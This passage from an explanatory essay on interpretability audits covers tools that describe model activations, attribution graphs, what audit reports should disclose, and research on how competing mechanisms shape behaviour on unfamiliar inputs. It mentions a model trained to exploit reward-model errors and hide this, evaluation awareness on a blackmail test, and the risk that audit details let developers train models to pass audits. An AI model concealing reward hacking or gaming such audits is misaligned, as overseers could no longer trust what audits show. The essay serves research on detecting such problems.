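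But on the blackmail test, the tool detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing, so it missed some awareness that was plain in the response. Sampling explains part of this. If a model's suspicion were present at 20 tokens of a 5,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens would include at least one of them only about 18% of the time. But sampling can't explain all of it, because even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

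The choice of layer can also hide a mechanism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the tool on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit errors in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. A tool trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint often produced descriptions that mentioned reward models. One trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned some of the resulting habits but not reward models. They trained the tools for their main evaluations, including the one for Opus 4.6, at that same two-thirds depth.

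Describing the activations at a single token takes about 500 tokens of output, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Even a full set of descriptions would show what the activations encode, but not how many pathways lead to an answer. A backup pathway that is inactive in a transcript might not appear in the descriptions.

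Attribution graphs show routes, but Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from them for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At that rate, an auditor who drew graphs for 40 suspicious responses could expect to understand about ten. The auditor could not assume that the 30 unexplained responses were free of problems. The ten might also be unrepresentative, since simple mechanisms are probably easier to recognise in a graph than redundant or widely distributed ones.

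Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards safety work that should bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a growing concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch from their text alone. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

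These changes are reasonable, since a partial tool can catch real problems. But an auditor would need a complete account of a model's mechanisms to certify that no other pathway exists, and producing such an account is no longer the main goal of two of the leading teams.

### What an audit report should disclose

The results above suggest several things that readers of an audit need to know before they can interpret a clean result:

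- **Where the auditors looked.** The report should list the model version, prompts, layers and types of component, and say what share of the tokens the auditors examined. "No sign of awareness" means much less if it rests on 50 tokens from one layer.
- **How they removed things.** This includes the replacement values, whether they removed components singly or together, and whether later components could respond. If they used conditional co-ablation, they should name the first pathway and explain how they found it.
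- **What the search finds when the answer is known.** Auditors should run it on models with planted mechanisms, including dormant ones, and report both misses and false alarms. A high average score isn't enough, as the four missing backups in GPT-2 small show.
- **How many attempts failed.** If the auditors could explain 10 of 40 responses, the report should give both numbers and describe how the other 30 differed.
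- **How much behaviour was left.** After removing every mechanism they found, auditors should measure what remains on a continuous scale. The logit difference of 1.27 that survived in GPT-2 small is direct evidence of something unexplained.
- **What confirmed each finding.** A description in words should count as a lead until an intervention, another method or the training data supports it.

Some of these details could help a developer train a model to pass the audit without removing the problem, so auditors may have reason to keep the exact prompts private. They can still publish the hit rates and coverage.

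A defensible conclusion for the animacy study might be: "After we removed the circuit, we found no compact replacement using EAP-IG in four models on these prompts. We did not test whether several mechanisms share the input we removed." This is narrower than "the model has no hidden mechanism".

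## Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

An audit covers the prompts the auditors chose, but people will use the model on others. Two mechanisms can produce the same output on every familiar input but different outputs on unfamiliar ones, so finding one of them isn't enough to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs. The problem can arise whenever a model uses a shortcut alongside a more general computation, as with direct associations in two-step questions or heuristics in arithmetic.

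### When two mechanisms stop agreeing

Suppose a model learns to name state capitals from examples in which the capital is also the state's largest city, such as Phoenix in Arizona. One mechanism recalls the capital, while a heuristic names the largest city. Each adds to the logit of the city it favours:

score of a city = h(x) if it is the largest city + r(x) if it is the capital

Here x is the question, h is the strength of the heuristic and r is the strength of recall. The table uses invented strengths for two models.

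| Model | Phoenix (Arizona) | Chicago (Illinois) | Springfield (Illinois) | Answer for Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 3, r = 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Chicago |
| h = 2, r = 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Springfield |

The models score identically on the training questions but answer differently for Illinois, whose capital is Springfield. A researcher who correctly identified the recall mechanism in the top model would still be wrong to expect the answer "Springfield".

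To predict the answer, the researcher needs to know what each mechanism outputs for Illinois and how strongly. Measuring each mechanism's contribution to the logit for Phoenix would give the strengths on familiar questions, but these can change with the question. If the bottom model had been trained on little text about South Dakota, r might fall to 1.5 while h stayed at 2, and the model would answer "Sioux Falls" instead of "Pierre". The researcher also needs to know how the mechanisms combine, since one might suppress the other instead of adding to the same total.

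### Memorising and generalising in one network

Grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples before it learns the general rule, is the best-studied case of this competition. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, modelled the network's output as a weighted sum:

logits = w_G × (generalising circuit's logits) + w_M × (memorising circuit's logits)

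Both circuits give correct answers on the training examples, but only the generalising circuit does so on new ones. The model's accuracy on new examples therefore depends on how much weight each circuit has in the output.

Varma and colleagues argue that weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, the one that produces larger logits from parameters of the same overall size. A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows because it has to store each new example, whereas a general rule already covers the new examples. Above some critical number of examples, the general rule is more efficient, and the network shifts towards it even if it memorised first.

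This theory predicted that a network that had already learned the rule would lose it if trained further on a small enough part of the same data, an effect Varma and colleagues believed nobody had reported. They confirmed it in one-layer transformers that added numbers modulo 113. When the remaining set was too small, accuracy on the other examples fell sharply to near zero, and the drop occurred at the same dataset size regardless of the strength of weight decay. They also looked for networks in which the two circuits were evenly matched, and at least six of 200 training runs near the critical size ended with middling accuracy on new examples.

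The theory is incomplete, because grokking also occurs without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that some other effect of training favours the general rule in those cases. They also expect language models to have many circuits of widely varying efficiency, so competition between just two kinds of circuit may be unusual.

Speed matters as well as efficiency. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long small transformers took to memorise random labels and, separately, how long they took to learn division modulo a prime number. The smaller models that could learn the task learned the rule faster than they could memorise, so they generalised without delay, even when they had room to memorise everything. Memorisation time depended almost entirely on f, the information in the dataset as a share of the model's estimated capacity:

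memorisation time ≈ 12.07 × exp(11.11 × f) passes through the data

This gives about 37 passes when f is 0.1 and about 1,030 when it is 0.4. In larger models f is smaller, so memorisation gets faster and eventually finishes first. The model size at which the two times were equal tracked the size at which consistent grokking began, but with a systematic offset.

Song and Ye fitted their curves to primes up to 139. The curves predicted that no model size would grok consistently on primes above about 168, and none of the sizes they tested did at 197 or 199. This method successfully predicted which mechanism a network acquires first, but it doesn't predict the answer to any particular question.

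### Memory against evidence in the prompt

A prompt can contain evidence that conflicts with what a model has memorised. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied this with sequences built from ten symbols. Each training sequence followed one of K tables of the probabilities of each next symbol after the current one. A two-layer transformer could memorise all K tables and use the prompt to recognise the right one. It could also predict without the stored tables, by counting which symbols had followed which in the prompt. Recognising a stored table takes less evidence than counting, but it fails when a sequence follows a new table.

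| Number of training tables | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | To recognise stored tables |
| About 94 to 7,000 | To count, and later to recognise stored tables |
| Above about 7,000 | To count, apparently permanently |

The upper threshold is an extrapolation, because a network that is still counting might switch later. In the middle range, the network's predictions on its training tables keep improving while it loses the ability to handle new tables, so a developer who tracked only the training tables would not notice the loss.

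Knowing the data and the architecture isn't always enough to predict the outcome. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks near the lower threshold that differed only in their random seeds. Some soon learned to count, while others still hadn't after 50,000 training steps. The researchers explain this as a race between two circuits, A and B, whose predictions the network mixes:

prediction = θ × (A's prediction) + (1 − θ) × (B's prediction)

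Training raises θ when A predicts better. A then receives more of the training signal, which increases its advantage, even if B would eventually have predicted better. To test this, Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the counting circuit, which roughly doubled the number of tables needed for counting to prevail over memorisation. Speeding up memorisation by telling the network which table applied raised that number about tenfold.

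The researchers also showed that the memorising circuit can override the prompt. This circuit encodes an estimate of the table in a single internal vector. When they copied that vector from a sequence that followed table B into one that followed table A, the network predicted according to B.

### Rules that agree on every training example

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether a model's internals can be used to predict which of two rules it will follow. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. One rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a stricter rule also requires proper nesting, so that no bracket closes before it opens. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither.

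| String | Type | Equal numbers | Proper nesting | Starts with an opening bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Familiar | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| ((() | Familiar | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| ))(( | Unfamiliar | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
|)(() | Unfamiliar | Valid | Invalid | Valid |

All the models scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On unfamiliar ones, some accepted nearly everything and others rejected nearly everything, as the two rules imply. Another 18 models classified them by the first bracket alone, a heuristic the researchers hadn't built into the task. These models can't have relied on that heuristic for familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong.

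Li and colleagues suspect that this heuristic is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. All 18 models had one layer and were trained without weight decay, while every one-layer model trained with weight decay learned to compare the numbers of brackets. If they are right, a mechanism can have no detectable effect on familiar inputs and still determine the answer on unfamiliar ones.

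The researchers then looked for attention heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head later rejected most of the badly nested strings. But only 68% of the models that rejected most of these strings had such a head, so its absence predicted behaviour much less reliably than its presence.

They also tried to predict the rule in held-out models. The scores below are ROC-AUC values, where 0.5 is chance. In the last column, the held-out models had a combination of depth and weight decay that was not in the predictor's training data.

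| Information used | Settings seen before | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Summary statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Looking inside the models was therefore worse than knowing how Li and colleagues had trained them, until the training settings were new.

The heads predicted the rule whether or not they helped carry it out. When the researchers made every head spread its attention evenly, models with one type of nesting head followed the nesting rule less, but models with another type followed it more, so heads of the second type had been weakening the rule they predicted. In a separate test on 79 models that turned English statements into questions, one kind of head again predicted the rule, but ablating it had almost no effect.

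These results show that a correlation can be enough for prediction. But to check which signs were reliable, the researchers needed many similar models whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs they already knew. A developer with one large model doesn't have a set of models like this to learn from.

### A known circuit on unusual prompts

Even a carefully studied circuit can predict a model's behaviour poorly outside the average case. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on some types of input, including benign ones. Adversarial circuit evaluation searches for the inputs on which a circuit and the full model differ most, instead of averaging the difference over all inputs.

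A circuit can have high average faithfulness and still fail badly on some prompts. Suppose its faithfulness is 0.95 on 95 prompts and −0.6 on the other five. The average is 0.87, but on those five prompts the circuit favours the wrong name.

The full model may still answer those five correctly by using components outside the circuit. Anyone predicting the model's behaviour from the circuit would then expect mistakes that the model doesn't make. This could happen because the model uses different components for different sentences. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits fell into recurring families. Similarly, Rai and colleagues found that circuits transferred in both directions in only 3 of the 21 pairs of IOI versions they tested.

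### Using a mechanism to predict errors

Researchers don't have to assume that a known mechanism still operates on a new input, because they can check. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, did this mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model. For IOI, their method works as follows:

1. Using familiar prompts, find the part of the residual stream that records whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence.
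2. Run the model on a new prompt and save its answer and the value of that part.
3. Copy the value into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. If the model chose the first name in the new prompt, check whether it now chooses the first name in the familiar ones too.

If the copied value has the expected effect, the model probably used its usual mechanism on the new prompt, so its answer is more likely to be right. The researchers compared this check with the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave its own output. The last two columns show how well each method ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is again chance.

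| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Mechanism check |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, with names from another language | 98% to 83% | 0.77 | 0.997 |
| Judging whether a price is in a range, with a different currency format | 96% to 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recalling facts, with different examples in the prompt | 90% to 78% | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, with distracting text | 65% to 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |

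The check did best on eight of the ten altered tasks. Its advantage was small on the exam questions, which cover many subjects and probably don't share one mechanism. On the unaltered exam questions, confidence did slightly better than the check (0.81 against 0.79).

This is strong evidence that knowledge of a mechanism can help detect errors. But the check requires the new prompt and the model's answer to it, so it flags likely mistakes as they happen and doesn't identify in advance which kinds of prompt will cause them. Huang and colleagues also chose alterations they already knew would lower accuracy.

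*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), a study of the production model Claude 3.5 Haiku, comes closer to a forecast. It investigates how Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. Certain attention heads attend to the previous line break, which helps the model count the characters since then. When the researchers examined these heads on a wider range of text, the heads sometimes attended to the characters "@@" instead. In files that record changes to code, "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to start counting.

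This suggested that "@@" would disrupt the count in ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning. When the researchers inserted it into a passage without changing the line's length, Haiku stopped predicting the line break. They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction, but a few, mainly pairs used in code or as separators, disrupted that prediction badly. Pairs that received more attention from the heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

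The prediction worked because Gurnee and colleagues had learned how the mechanism responds to other kinds of text. The earlier South Dakota example lacked that information. But they found only one weakness, and didn't estimate how often Haiku makes such errors in normal use or how many have other causes. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures to generalise as a significant challenge for interpretability.

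### What three heuristics leave unexplained

Predicting a language model's behaviour might not require much knowledge of its mechanisms if simple heuristics accounted for nearly all of that behaviour. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) report that three heuristics explain up to 98% of the variance in the log-probabilities that models give to words. These are how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding few words in a large body of text, and how similar its meaning is to that of its context. The researchers tested more than 1,400 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

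The 98% figure comes from an early stage of training, when models rely most on how common each word is. The share of variance explained peaked at between 86% and 98%, depending on the model, and then fell. After the first steps of training, it never dropped below 50%, even in the largest models. That is a lot for three simple measures, but they leave up to half of the variance unexplained in some fully trained models.

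Michaelov and colleagues think the remainder reflects more complex cues. The fit fell most in the largest Pythia models, when they were already outperforming smaller models on standard benchmarks.

Even a fit of 98% could miss a mechanism that controls the model's behaviour in rare situations. Suppose log-probabilities have a variance of 9, and on one word in a thousand a separate mechanism raises the log-probability by 8, which makes the word about 3,000 times more likely. That mechanism adds about 0.001 × 8² = 0.064 to the variance, or 0.7% of the total, so leaving it out would barely affect the fit.

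The researchers excluded sentences with capitalised words after the first word, which removed most sentences with names. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether heuristics explain answers like "Austin" or "Mary". The fit also doesn't establish that the models compute these heuristics, since any good predictor of text will give common phrases a high probability.

Some evidence suggests that such heuristics can override other mechanisms when they shouldn't. Michaelov and colleagues found that models give common words more probability than the preceding few words justify. They also cite earlier studies in which larger models still predicted common phrases when the context called for something else, perhaps even more strongly than smaller models did.

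### Testing behaviour directly

A sceptic could reply that the best way to learn what a model does on unfamiliar inputs is to try some. The output combines every mechanism at its actual strength, including mechanisms that nobody has found. Li and colleagues used this kind of test to learn which rule the bracket models followed, and anyone with a few badly nested strings could do the same without examining attention heads.

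I think this argument is right when testers can fairly sample the inputs that matter, but weaker when failures are rare or nobody knows which inputs to try. If a model fails on one input in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 inputs will miss the problem about 90% of the time. Few testers would think to put "@@" in the middle of a paragraph. Gurnee and colleagues had a reason to try it, but they still had to run the model to find out whether they were right.

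### Whether spare routes make behaviour more stable

Redundancy might also make unfamiliar inputs less of a problem. If several mechanisms produce the right answer, an input that makes one fail may not affect the others. In the Pizza network, for example, one circle can supply the answer for pairs of numbers that another handles badly.

How much this helps depends on what a route does when it fails. Suppose two routes each add 3 to the logit difference on familiar inputs. If one adds nothing on an unfamiliar input, the total drops from 6 to 3 and the model still answers correctly. If it instead subtracts 4, the total is −1 and the model answers incorrectly, even though the other route still adds 3.

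Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits may compensate for damage on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. When they made attention uniform in their bracket models, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, while accuracy on unfamiliar strings often changed substantially. The two changes were only weakly correlated (0.24). But the researchers didn't identify any backup circuits. A model can judge every familiar string by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets, which it can do with uniform attention, so the damaged models may simply have been left with this easier rule.

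Spare routes also help less if they share a weak point, as refusal mechanisms can. When each of two routes fails on 10% of unfamiliar inputs, both fail on only 1% if their failures are independent, but on as many as 10% if they aren't. Researchers could measure how much the failures overlap by disabling each route in turn and recording which unfamiliar inputs the other gets wrong.
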